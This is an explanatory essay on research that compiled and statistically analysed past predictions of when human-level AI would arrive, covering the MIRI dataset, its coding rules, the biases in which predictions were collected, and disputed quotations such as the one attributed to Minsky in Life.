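# Statistical studies of past predictions about when AI will arrive

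## What are these datasets, and why were they made?

For over seventy years, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published predictions of when machines will match human intelligence. Since 2012, a handful of researchers have collected these predictions, turned each one into a date and looked for patterns in the dates. Nearly all of their work uses a single collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The collection contains 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which give a date for AI's arrival or enough information to infer one.

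Most of these predictions are about human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's in all areas. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the paper that made the collection known, uses "AI" in this older sense and notes that "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, would be less ambiguous. A timeline prediction is a statement that gives, or can be read as giving, a date for human-level AI. Some are easy to interpret, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human. Others are much vaguer. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as saying in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years".

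Many predictions about AI contain no date, so the collection is much larger than the set of timelines. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what we should expect of the future. This includes conditional claims (if human-level AI is cheap to run and easy to copy, it will cause mass unemployment), plans (scan a human brain and simulate the scan), and arguments that AI is impossible or needs some philosophical breakthrough first. The statistical studies use only the timelines.

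### Why collect them?

A weather forecaster finds out each day whether the previous day's prediction was right, so after a year or so anyone can work out how good the forecaster is. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, and by 2012 it hadn't, so someone who predicted it for 2040 had no track record on the question. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was good reason to doubt such predictions even before looking at the data. They drew on psychological research which found that experts' performance depends heavily on prompt feedback, which most people who predict AI don't get.

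Researchers can look at many predictions together and ask whether they seem to be based on knowledge. If experts know something that other people don't, one might expect their dates to differ from other people's and to agree reasonably well with each other. Dates chosen for some other reason might fall conveniently within the predictor's lifetime, or stay the same number of years away as time passes.

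This evidence is indirect and can mislead in both directions. Two groups can give the same spread of dates even if one is more accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. A difference between groups also isn't necessarily due to bias. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, notes that people who work specifically on AGI might be more optimistic than other AI researchers because they are closer to the work and can see that it is promising.

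The researchers also had practical reasons for this work. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue that it is important to know how far to trust predictions about human-level AI, because it would transform society and many people think it could be extremely dangerous. Muehlhauser was advising a funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, and had encountered the view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, so current forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. He wanted to know whether the record of past predictions justified adjusting current forecasts for this, and by how much.

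### Who built the data, and who used it

Wang and Potter gathered the predictions by searching the literature. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, then sorted them into categories. Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave each timeline prediction a single year. The Singularity Institute funded the work, and in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012) Armstrong thanks the institute and Luke Muehlhauser for commissioning it. Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

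The collection is usually called the "MIRI dataset", after the institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute agreed to change its name as part of a deal to sell its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. It announced the new name in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

The first analysis was Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), posted on the web forum LessWrong on 17 August 2012. It consists mostly of graphs and the patterns Armstrong saw in them by eye. Five days later he released the data in two versions, one with the years he had assigned and one without, and encouraged readers to use the second to assign their own. The full paper, written with Sotala, appeared that autumn in the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference in Pilsen on 5 and 6 November. Armstrong also presented the results at that year's Singularity Summit.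 In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute concluded that supporters should take any predicted date "with a large grain of salt" and should not be confident either that AI is near or that it is far off.

The 2014 paper used the same data as the 2012 paper, so its agreement with the earlier results isn't independent confirmation. It summarises those results briefly, and most of it consists of case studies of five famous predictions.

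AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI where Katja Grace did much of the work, was next to work on the collection. Grace used an edited version in September 2014 for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts (2015) published that version the following May on a page titled *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The editing cut the 95 timeline predictions to about 65, and AI Impacts reinterpreted the statements using different rules from Armstrong's. It did not check which of the 2012 findings held up in the edited data, reasoning that they were mostly qualitative (whether two graphs look alike, for example), so a different verdict might reflect a different judge rather than different data. It did study some of the same questions with its own methods.

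Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy, and his *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) relied heavily on AI Impacts' work. In 2016 he followed it with his review of past forecasts, for which he read several histories of AI and found the original sources of many predictions to read them in context.

That same spring, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, wrote that he was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had shared the data, which allowed Grace to catch it. He added that the mistake did not affect other reasons to doubt the experts, such as how widely they disagreed and how many predictions had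 already failed. A note since added to the institute's old newsletter says that the paper's findings "are based on a dataset error", which is too sweeping because the other findings do not depend on that column.

A small group of people did all of this work. Muehlhauser commissioned the data and later reviewed the forecasts in it. The dataset includes Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stands by. These connections don't seem to have softened Muehlhauser's review, in which he warns that the sample is not very diverse and may be heavily biased, partly because of who searched for the predictions.

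### How to read the numbers

The studies use a few simple statistics, which are easiest to see on a small scale. Here are five invented predictions.

| Predictor | Year of the prediction | Date given for AI | Time to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1970 | 1990 | 20 years |
| B | 1995 | 2020 | 25 years |
| C | 2000 | 2030 | 30 years |
| D | 2005 | 2025 | 20 years |
| E | 2010 | 2210 | 200 years |

The median is the middle value once the dates are in order, here 2025. The mean is the sum of the dates divided by their number, here 2055, which is later than four of the five predictions. E alone causes the gap, and if E had said 3010, the mean would rise to 2215 while the median stayed at 2025. The real data have this problem because they include a prediction made in 2012 for the year 3012. AI Impacts calls the means in its own version of the data "fairly meaningless" for this reason, and medians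 are the better guide throughout.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the dates are. It is calculated by squaring each date's distance from the mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For the five predictions it is about 79 years, and without E it is about 16. Armstrong and colleagues left out predictions beyond 2100 when they calculated it, and the example shows that a choice like that can change the result a lot.

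Time to AI is the number of years between when a prediction was made and the date it gives for AI. A and D name dates 35 years apart, but both put AI 20 years away. The complaint that AI is "always twenty years away" is about time to AI, so a list of predicted dates alone isn't enough to check it.

A histogram groups values into ranges and draws a bar for each range, whose height shows how many values fall in it. The choice of ranges affects the picture. With ranges of 11–20 and 21–30 years, the example has two bars of two predictions each, with E far to the right. With ranges of 16–25 and 26–35 years, three of the five predictions fall in one bar, and it looks as though predictors favour a particular distance. The choice matters less in a set of 95 predictions, but it still has some effect.

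A cumulative curve shows the share of predictors who expect AI by each year. In the example, it stays at zero until 1990, when it rises to 20%. It reaches 40% in 2020, 60% in 2025 and 80% in 2030, then stays flat until E's prediction brings it to 100% in 2210. The median is the year in which the curve reaches or passes 50%. The 60% in 2025 means that three of the five people named that year or an earlier one, not that AI had a 60% chance of arriving by then. The curve also still includes A's prediction, which failed in 1990. AI Impacts drew a separate curve for predictions made since 2000, partly to keep very old predictions from obscuring the results.

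The last of these statistics is the correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1. When *r* is near zero, knowing one quantity (such as a predictor's age) barely helps you guess the other (time to AI), at least if the relation is a simple rise or fall.

### The questions

Armstrong and Sotala asked four things of the data.

If experts and other people predict much the same dates, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that expertise adds little. Comparing the two groups requires a reliable record of who is an expert, and Grace's correction showed that the 2012 analysis did not have one.

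In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. The suspected reason is wishful thinking, because if AI could save people from death, they have a motive to expect it just in time. Under the strict form of the law, the predicted date falls right at the end of the predictor's life, so the test is to compare that date with the predictor's life expectancy.

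Some people suspect that predictors always put AI about twenty years away for professional reasons. A date two decades off is close enough to make their work seem relevant, and far enough away that they will have retired before anyone can call it wrong. Armstrong started from a popular version of this idea with a range of 20 to 30 years, and the later paper tested 15 to 25. Muehlhauser suggests a more innocent explanation for this sort of pattern. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to it and anything later seems overconfident.

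If people today say AI is about as far away as earlier forecasters wrongly said it was, they may be making the same mistakes. Armstrong thought this likely, but allowed that AI might be close this time, or that modern experts might have better information.

AI Impacts later also asked whether predictions differ depending on where they come from. The dataset consists mainly of public statements that people chose to make, and someone who thinks AI is a long way off has less reason to write about it. A commenter on Armstrong's first post had made the same point and suggested separating people who volunteered a view from people who gave one in a survey. In 2015, AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of similar groups.

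## How is a vague statement about thinking machines turned into a date?

Some of the 95 timeline predictions give a range of years, some summarise a survey, and some are about a machine with the mind of a child or one far more intelligent than any person. Very few take the form "there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040". Armstrong wanted all of them on one graph, so he gave each a coded median, a single year that represents when the predictor expected human-level AI, although many predictors never named a year.

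A coder has to decide what a prediction is about before looking for a date. Kurzweil's statement about the Turing test needs no interpretation. But Armstrong and Sotala point out that when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, someone has to read the paper carefully to find out what would count as one. They accept that a predictor may disagree with the claim a coder extracts. They also warn coders not to weaken arguments they like, or strengthen ones they dislike, while making them testable.

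### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong published his rules along with the data. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. When a predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, Armstrong used that year.

For a survey, or any other collection of opinions, he took the prediction of the median expert, which discards a lot of information. For example, in 1972 Donald Michie ran the earliest survey on the subject, among British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser (2016), 27% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median respondent is in the middle group, whose midpoint is 35 years, so the survey is recorded as a prediction of 2007. That date doesn't reflect the 42% who expected AI after 2022.

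The rule also gives a whole survey the same weight as one journalist's guess. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 answers in Michie's survey, which is more than the total number of pre-2005 predictions in the MIRI dataset. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* had already asked whether Armstrong was losing valuable data this way, since some surveys were detailed enough to split into separate predictions. AI Impacts instead removed large surveys from its edited version of the dataset.

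Some predictors gave a date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligent AI. Armstrong used these dates unadjusted. Someone who expects a less-than-human machine by 2030 presumably expects a human-level one later, so the coded median is too early. The coded median is probably too late for someone who expects superintelligence by 2030. Armstrong left the dates unadjusted because the list had roughly equal numbers of each kind and few of either. The errors may therefore roughly cancel in an average if they are similar in size, but the individual dates are still wrong.

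Every year Armstrong chose was either in the prediction or the midpoint of a range. That limits how much a coder can invent, but it doesn't settle how to date "within thirty years" or "during this century". If someone said "within thirty years" in 2000, they could have meant a range from 2000 to 2030, with a midpoint of 2015, or just 2030. "During this century", said in 2010, could be 2055 or 2100. Armstrong read extracts from the papers and made a judgement call each time.

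These calls could affect one of the main results, Armstrong and Sotala's finding that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common. If a coder treats "within" as a range, then "within thirty years", "within forty years" and "within fifty years" become 15, 20 and 25 years. Some of the cluster at 15 to 25 years could therefore come from the coding, though the published rules don't show how often Armstrong read such phrases as ranges.

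He did all of this coding alone. He called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary" and wrote that biases would certainly have crept in.

### Two bounds instead of one date

AI Impacts recorded one or both of two years for each statement, instead of trying to find a single year. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is still less likely than not.

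AI Impacts gives the example "AI will not be here by 2080", which has a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker might expect AI in 2090 or never. "AI will arrive in about 2045" has both a minPY and a maxIY of 2045. Most predictors didn't mention probabilities, so AI Impacts also had to interpret their words, which it says it did roughly.

The two years are easiest to understand as bounds. Suppose that a person, if pressed, would name a year *T* by which AI is exactly as likely as not to have arrived. A statement that AI is more likely than not by some year means that *T* is that year or earlier. A statement that AI is less likely than not at some year means that *T* is that year or later. If AI Impacts has read the statements correctly, then

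maxIY ≤ *T* ≤ minPY.

For "in about 2045" the bounds meet and *T* is 2045. For "not by 2080" there is only a lower bound.

The bounds depend on the dates people were discussing as well as on what they believed. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive by 2020 will say yes if asked about 2060, and the minPY will be 2060. AI Impacts therefore warns that its cumulative curve of minPY dates shows the latest dates people could have meant. The curve of their real even-chance dates would lie somewhat to the left.

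AI Impacts says that either approach can mislead. Suppose that in 2000 one person said AI would come "in about 100 years" and another said "within about 100 years". They probably meant much the same thing. If Armstrong treated the second statement as a range, he would get 2100 for the first and 2050 for the second. The minPY is 2100 for both, which seems closer to what they meant.

AI Impacts' approach does badly with a remark like "AI will obviously exist before 3000". The minPY is 3000, and anyone who later sees that number in a table may forget that the speaker expected AI long before then. Armstrong's range rule isn't much help either, since the midpoint would be 2500 if someone made the remark in 2000.

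### What is the middle of a wide range?

The midpoint rule works well enough for "2030 to 2045", but much less well for John McCarthy's 1977 prediction of "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range is (5 + 500) / 2 = 252.5 years, which rounds down to 252 and gives a coded median of 2229.

The geometric mean, another way to find a middle, is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. Here that is √(5 × 500) = √2,500 = 50 years, which gives 2027. Fifty is ten times the shortest wait and a tenth of the longest, so it is the middle of the range by ratio. The two methods give dates 202 years apart for McCarthy's prediction.

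I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, expressed his own range as a ratio. In a 1959 report he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 20 / 1.5 = 13⅓ years and 20 × 1.5 = 30 years. The arithmetic midpoint is 21⅔ years and the geometric mean is 20, so the coded median is 1980 using the midpoint and 1979 using the geometric mean.

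One formula covers both cases. Suppose a range runs from *m* / *k* to *m* × *k*. The geometric mean is always *m*, while the arithmetic midpoint is

*m* × (*k* + 1/*k*) / 2.

For Good, *k* is 1.5, so the midpoint is about 8% larger than *m*. For McCarthy, *m* is 50 and *k* is 10, so the midpoint is about five times as large as *m*. The wider the predicted range, the more the resulting date depends on the choice of method.

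| Statement | Range | Arithmetic midpoint, rounded down | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | 13⅓ to 30 years | 21 years (1980) | 20 years (1979) |
| McCarthy, 1977 | 5 to 500 years | 252 years (2229) | 50 years (2027) |
| McCarthy as Minsky quoted him, 1981 | 4 to 400 years | 202 years (2183) | 40 years (2021) |

The last row comes from a 1981 article that Muehlhauser found. In it, Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, repeated McCarthy's remark with slightly different numbers. Under Armstrong's rule, that small difference shortens the predicted wait by 50 years.

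Which middle is right depends on what McCarthy meant. If he thought every year in the range was equally likely, the arithmetic midpoint is correct, and he gave AI only about a 9% chance of arriving in the first 50 years. If he thought each doubling of the wait was equally likely (5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, and so on), the geometric mean is correct and the chance was 50%. He may have meant neither. In the same 1977 article, he said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In context, "five to 500 years" sounds more like a refusal to give a date. AI Impacts' definitions come closer to preserving this, since they would give a maxIY of 1982 and a minPY of 2477 instead of a single year.

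McCarthy's remark didn't affect the published results. Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992 in the collection, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

Good's 20-year estimate was also conditional, a problem that no choice of average can fix. It applied only "if it is done during the next 100 years", which he thought was "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he put the chance of that at 60%. If half of that 60% fell in the first 20 years, he gave the artificial brain only a 30% chance of arriving by 1979, and the date by which he gave it an even chance was later. A coded median of 1979 or 1980 is about right only if "odds on" meant close to certain. The earliest year by which his words plainly imply better-than-even odds is 2059.

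In 1962 Good guessed that machines able to set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far beyond any human intellect, "within the twentieth century". In 1970 he gave a date of about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Armstrong's rules turn the first prediction into 1978 and the last into 1994. The 1965 prediction becomes 1982 if "within the twentieth century" is read as a range and 2000 if it is read as an end date. Depending on that judgement call, Good's predicted dates either get steadily later or jump to 2000 and then move back to 1994.

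### Checking the quotations

All of this assumes that the words in the spreadsheet accurately and fairly report what the predictor said. Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between the original sources and later accounts. He also reports that much of the dataset was compiled without access to primary sources.

In one of the most quoted early forecasts, Herbert Simon, another pioneer of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". On its own, this looks like a prediction of human-level AI by 1980, or 1970 if "within" is treated as a range and the midpoint is used. Muehlhauser read the surrounding passage and found the prediction much less clear. Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He expected people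 to keep the advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He thought that in twenty years they would be "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of an organisation.

Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI. The argument isn't conclusive, because comparative advantage applies even when machines can do every job, and Simon separated what would be technologically possible from what would make economic sense. The context doesn't make his claim about technology any less sweeping. But he expected only modest change in working life, which is hard to reconcile with machines that match people at everything. A careful coder could reasonably record 1980 as the predicted date or leave the statement out.

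Simon's 1957 forecast is even harder to code. He said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser reads this as optimism about the next few decades, partly because Simon predicted in the same talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But Simon gave no date for the broader claim, and Armstrong's rules don't allow a coder to apply the ten-year chess deadline to it.

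Minsky's 1961 statement that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime" is also hard to date. A coder could turn "our lifetime" into Minsky's life expectancy, but that would build in the pattern that the Maes-Garreau test is meant to detect. "May" also doesn't clearly imply that the event is more likely than not.

The most troublesome case is a 1970 *Life* article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". That means 1973 to 1978, and Armstrong's rule gives 1975.

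Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites Daniel Crevier's history of AI, which says Minsky denied it vehemently as soon as the article appeared, and Pamela McCorduck's, which mentions a long written rebuttal that Muehlhauser didn't have. In a later interview Minsky said that Darrach had made up the quotation. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but that the team was changing computers at the time and had demonstrated nothing to him.

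The article has other errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Muehlhauser doesn't treat Minsky's denial as proof either. Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for that is the 1981 article. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is optimistic but much longer than eight years. On balance, Darrach's many other errors make the quotation too unreliable to use as Minsky's forecast.

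Grace noted that the MIRI dataset lists Darrach as the predictor for this entry. This avoids attributing disputed words to Minsky, but it credits a journalist with a forecast that he presented as someone else's. Darrach also wrote that he had checked the timetable with other AI researchers, and that a common reply was "give us 15 years". If they are the predictors, the date is 1985. The article could therefore count as an expert's prediction, a journalist's prediction or an informal survey. The choice also affects which group the entry belongs to when experts are compared with other people, and whose lifetime to use when testing whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes.

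The same difficulty comes up whenever one person reports another's expectations. In 1988 Moravec wrote that McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is Moravec's recollection, 25 years later, of a goal that McCarthy may not have expected to reach on time, but a coder could enter it as McCarthy's prediction for 1973.

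### How much does the coding change the results?

AI Impacts compared Armstrong's coding with its own. The figures below match those in the most recent version of AI Impacts' page, from December 2020.

| | Armstrong's coding, original data | Armstrong's coding, edited data | minPY, edited data | maxIY, edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

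The edited data contains a different set of predictions from the original data but keeps Armstrong's coding. The median stays at 2030, and the mean rises by six years. A very distant date raises the mean more when there are fewer other dates. A single prediction a thousand years out raises the mean of 95 predictions by about 10 years and the mean of 65 by about 15, so having fewer predictions could account for most of the rise.

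The last three columns all use the edited data, so the differences between them come from the coding. Replacing Armstrong's dates with minPY dates moves the median from 2030 to 2037 and the mean from 2046 to 2067. One would expect a later median, because a minPY is the latest date a predictor could have meant, and because AI Impacts' approach codes "within thirty years" as 30 years, while Armstrong's may code it as 15. A few very distant entries could explain the larger shift in the mean.

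The typical date predicted in the collection is therefore fairly robust, falling in the 2030s under each of these codings.

The codings may still disagree about individual predictions. A median depends only on how many dates fall on each side of it, so two coders could differ by decades on many entries and still get nearly the same median. Other statistics are more sensitive to these disagreements. Armstrong and Sotala counted how many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and how many fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Reading "within thirty years" as 15 years or as 30 can move a prediction into or out of either count.

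### What would a second coder have added?

Armstrong seems to have wanted an independent check of his dates. He asked readers who assigned their own dates to decide on their criteria in advance, and to report whether their results were similar to his or very different. AI Impacts recoded the data, but with different rules, so any difference between its figures and his could come from the rules, the person applying them, or both.

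Testing how much the dates depend on the coder would require two people to apply the same written rules to the same statements independently. A simple agreement score would be the share of predictions that they date within, say, five years of each other. If the score were 95%, Armstrong's judgement calls would hardly matter, but if it were 60%, a histogram with five-year bars would reflect a good deal of the coder's judgement as well as the predictors' views.

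For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether "within thirty years" is a range or an end date, researchers often use Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each choose "end date" 70% of the time and agree on 80% of the statements. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 80%.

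A second coding would also have let Armstrong and Sotala run every test twice and see which results held both times. The coders could have worked without knowing who made each prediction or what patterns the study was looking for. A coder who expects predictions to put AI twenty years away may be a little too ready to read an ambiguous phrase that way. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them, but the coding procedure they describe doesn't include hiding the predictors' names.

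Armstrong did use several judges for a related task. A commenter on his post *Kurzweil's predictions: good accuracy, poor self-assessment* had advised him to find independent raters and keep them blind. For their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in one of Kurzweil's books into 172 statements and had nine volunteers assess them, each in a different random order. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* described resolving unclear terms as perhaps the most important part of the job. The volunteers had to decide what a word like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt.

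The nine volunteers gave 46% of the statements they assessed a rating of false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave 57% of theirs one of those ratings. The gap may have arisen because different people interpreted the same book differently, but it may also be due to the procedure, since the second group could choose which statements to assess and could see other people's answers.

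A second coder would have helped much more with dating "within thirty years" than with dating the prediction attributed to Minsky in *Life*. Two people who read the same extract from the magazine would probably both have written down 1975, but their agreement would not have revealed that Minsky denied saying it.

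## Which predictions were included, and which were missed?

The results depend on which predictions are in the spreadsheet, however carefully a coder dates them. The collection began with 257 predictions. Armstrong could date 95 of them, and AI Impacts later cut these to about 65. Some kinds of opinion were more likely than others to drop out, and some were never collected.

### From 257 to 65

The first cut was the larger one and removed 162 predictions that had no date and no way to infer one. Armstrong and Sotala separated arguments that AI is impossible from the timelines and put them in a mixed category called "issues and metastatements". The undated predictions also included philosophical claims that can't be graphed by date, such as the one in *AI timeline predictions* that computers can't think because they don't have bodies.

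AI Impacts then removed several kinds of entry from the 95:

- Summaries of large surveys. The original data included a few of these as single predictions, and AI Impacts thought that a survey median and one person's public statement were too different to analyse together.
- Duplicates, where the same prediction seemed to have come in from two sources.
- Repeat predictions that one person made less than ten years apart, presumably because someone who restates a view after three years adds little new evidence.
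- Entries that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, if AI Impacts couldn't correct the bias.
- Entries that didn't seem to be about general AI, and so didn't belong in a study of human-level AI.

AI Impacts also corrected typos and added some predictions that the original search had missed. Since the total still fell by 30, it must have removed more than 30. The last sheet of its spreadsheet lists the deleted entries, most with an explanation, so readers can reverse decisions they disagree with. AI Impacts kept changing the list as it found gaps and mistakes, so 65 is the count at one point in time.

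### One person, several entries

Duplicates matter because the statistics count every entry as separate evidence. Grace found that five people appear at least twice in the original data: Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Good, Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Their entries make up a little over 10% of the 95.

Suppose five people expect AI in 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060, so the median is 2040. If the person who expects it in 2030 says so in three interviews, and all three are entered in the dataset, the median falls to 2030. Errors like this probably don't cancel out, since the people with several entries will tend to be those who talk about AI most often.

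The ten-year rule deals with much of this, but its effect can depend on which prediction an editor keeps first. Good made predictions in 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970. An editor who starts with the 1959 prediction can also keep the one from 1970, but an editor who starts with the 1962 prediction has to remove the other three. The rule also lets a person count twice after a decade, which is reasonable if they have reconsidered the question and less so if they are repeating themselves.

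### "Not by 2029"

A reverse prediction is a statement that AI will not have arrived by a given date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two cases where the original dataset left out such predictions.

In 2002, Kurzweil made a bet with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, with $20,000 at stake. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029, and Kapor wins otherwise. The dataset recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and left Kapor out. But according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor made the prediction, that no machine would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Armstrong's rules excluded Kapor because they require a date for AI's arrival, and he had only given a date by which it would not have arrived. AI Impacts' terms can record both predictions,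 with a minPY of 2029 for Kurzweil and a maxIY of 2029 for Kapor.

In the other case AI Impacts describes, a group apparently had three answers to choose from: AI within 70 years, AI much later, or no AI at all. The dataset contained several predictions of 70 years from this group, but nothing from the people who picked the other two answers.

In an invented example set in 2000, nine people privately expect AI to arrive in 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2080, 2100, 2150 and 2200, and a tenth expects it never to arrive. The median answer is 2070, halfway between the fifth and sixth. An interviewer asks all ten whether AI will arrive by a certain year, and someone compiling predictions records only the people who say yes.

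| Year in the question | Yes | No | Entries in the dataset | Median of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 8 | two predictions of 2030 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 4 | 6 | four predictions of 2050 | 2050 |
| 2100 | 7 | 3 | seven predictions of 2100 | 2100 |

The median is always the year that the interviewer chose. What the ten people believe affects only the number of entries.

AI Impacts warns that ignoring reverse predictions can make the dates too early, as happens in the first two rows. In the last row the date is too late, because even the person who expects AI in 2020 is counted as predicting 2100. The direction of the error depends on the question. Recording the people who say no would fix most of this error. Six out of ten say no to 2050 and seven out of ten say yes to 2100, so the group's median is between those years.

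AI Impacts says that it has at least partly removed this bias from its edited version, but editing cannot remove a subtler form of it. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it in their books, but the others have no reason to. If each author has the middle of a decade in mind (2005, 2015 and so on), the median of all ten predictions is 2050, but someone compiling predictions from the books would find only the first five, whose median is 2025.

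### Claims that AI is impossible

The claim that AI is impossible is the most pessimistic forecast, but it gives no date to record in the dataset. According to *AI timeline predictions*, people were very willing to make this claim in the early days of computing. No prediction in the dataset made before the 1990s puts AI more than fifty years away, which on its own makes the early forecasts look uniformly hopeful. Armstrong called the later appearance of very long forecasts "something of an artefact", because people had become a little less likely to say "never" and more likely to say "in a century or two", which a coder can turn into a date.

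For example, suppose that in 1965 four of ten forecasters say AI will arrive in 20 years, two say 40 years and four say never. The dataset would omit the four who said never, so its median would be 20 years. Forty years later, another ten people give the same answers, except that four say 200 years instead of never. The dataset would now include all ten, and its median would be 40 years. The typical forecast would seem to have doubled, even though only the most doubtful forecasters answered differently.

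A median can include "never" answers, because "never" is later than any date and so goes at the end of the list. With the doubters included, the 1965 median is also 40 years. Surveys can collect such answers directly. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) records that a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute told participants they could answer "never".

Some philosophical objections to AI, though, should not be recorded as predictions of "never". John Searle's Chinese Room argument says that running a program isn't enough for a mind. Armstrong and Sotala note that some versions of the argument would still stand if a machine behaved exactly like a human, so someone can accept them and still expect a machine that does everything a person does. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser read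 Dreyfus's 1965 report and concluded that he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus made no prediction about what other methods might achieve by 2050.

Other early doubters didn't name a year, so their remarks couldn't be counted as timeline predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came up. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was not at all converted, and later said that he did not know what was going to happen.

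Muehlhauser adds that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and that sceptics may have had less motivation than optimists to write about it. The few forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s that gave dates are therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. Many respondents to Michie's survey expected a long wait, which suggests that the field was more cautious than those forecasts. But some of the early optimism had worn off by 1972, so the survey isn't firm evidence of what researchers would have said in 1960.

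### Whose predictions were easy to find?

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited dataset according to who made them.

| Group | Forecasts | Share of the 65 |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| A close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
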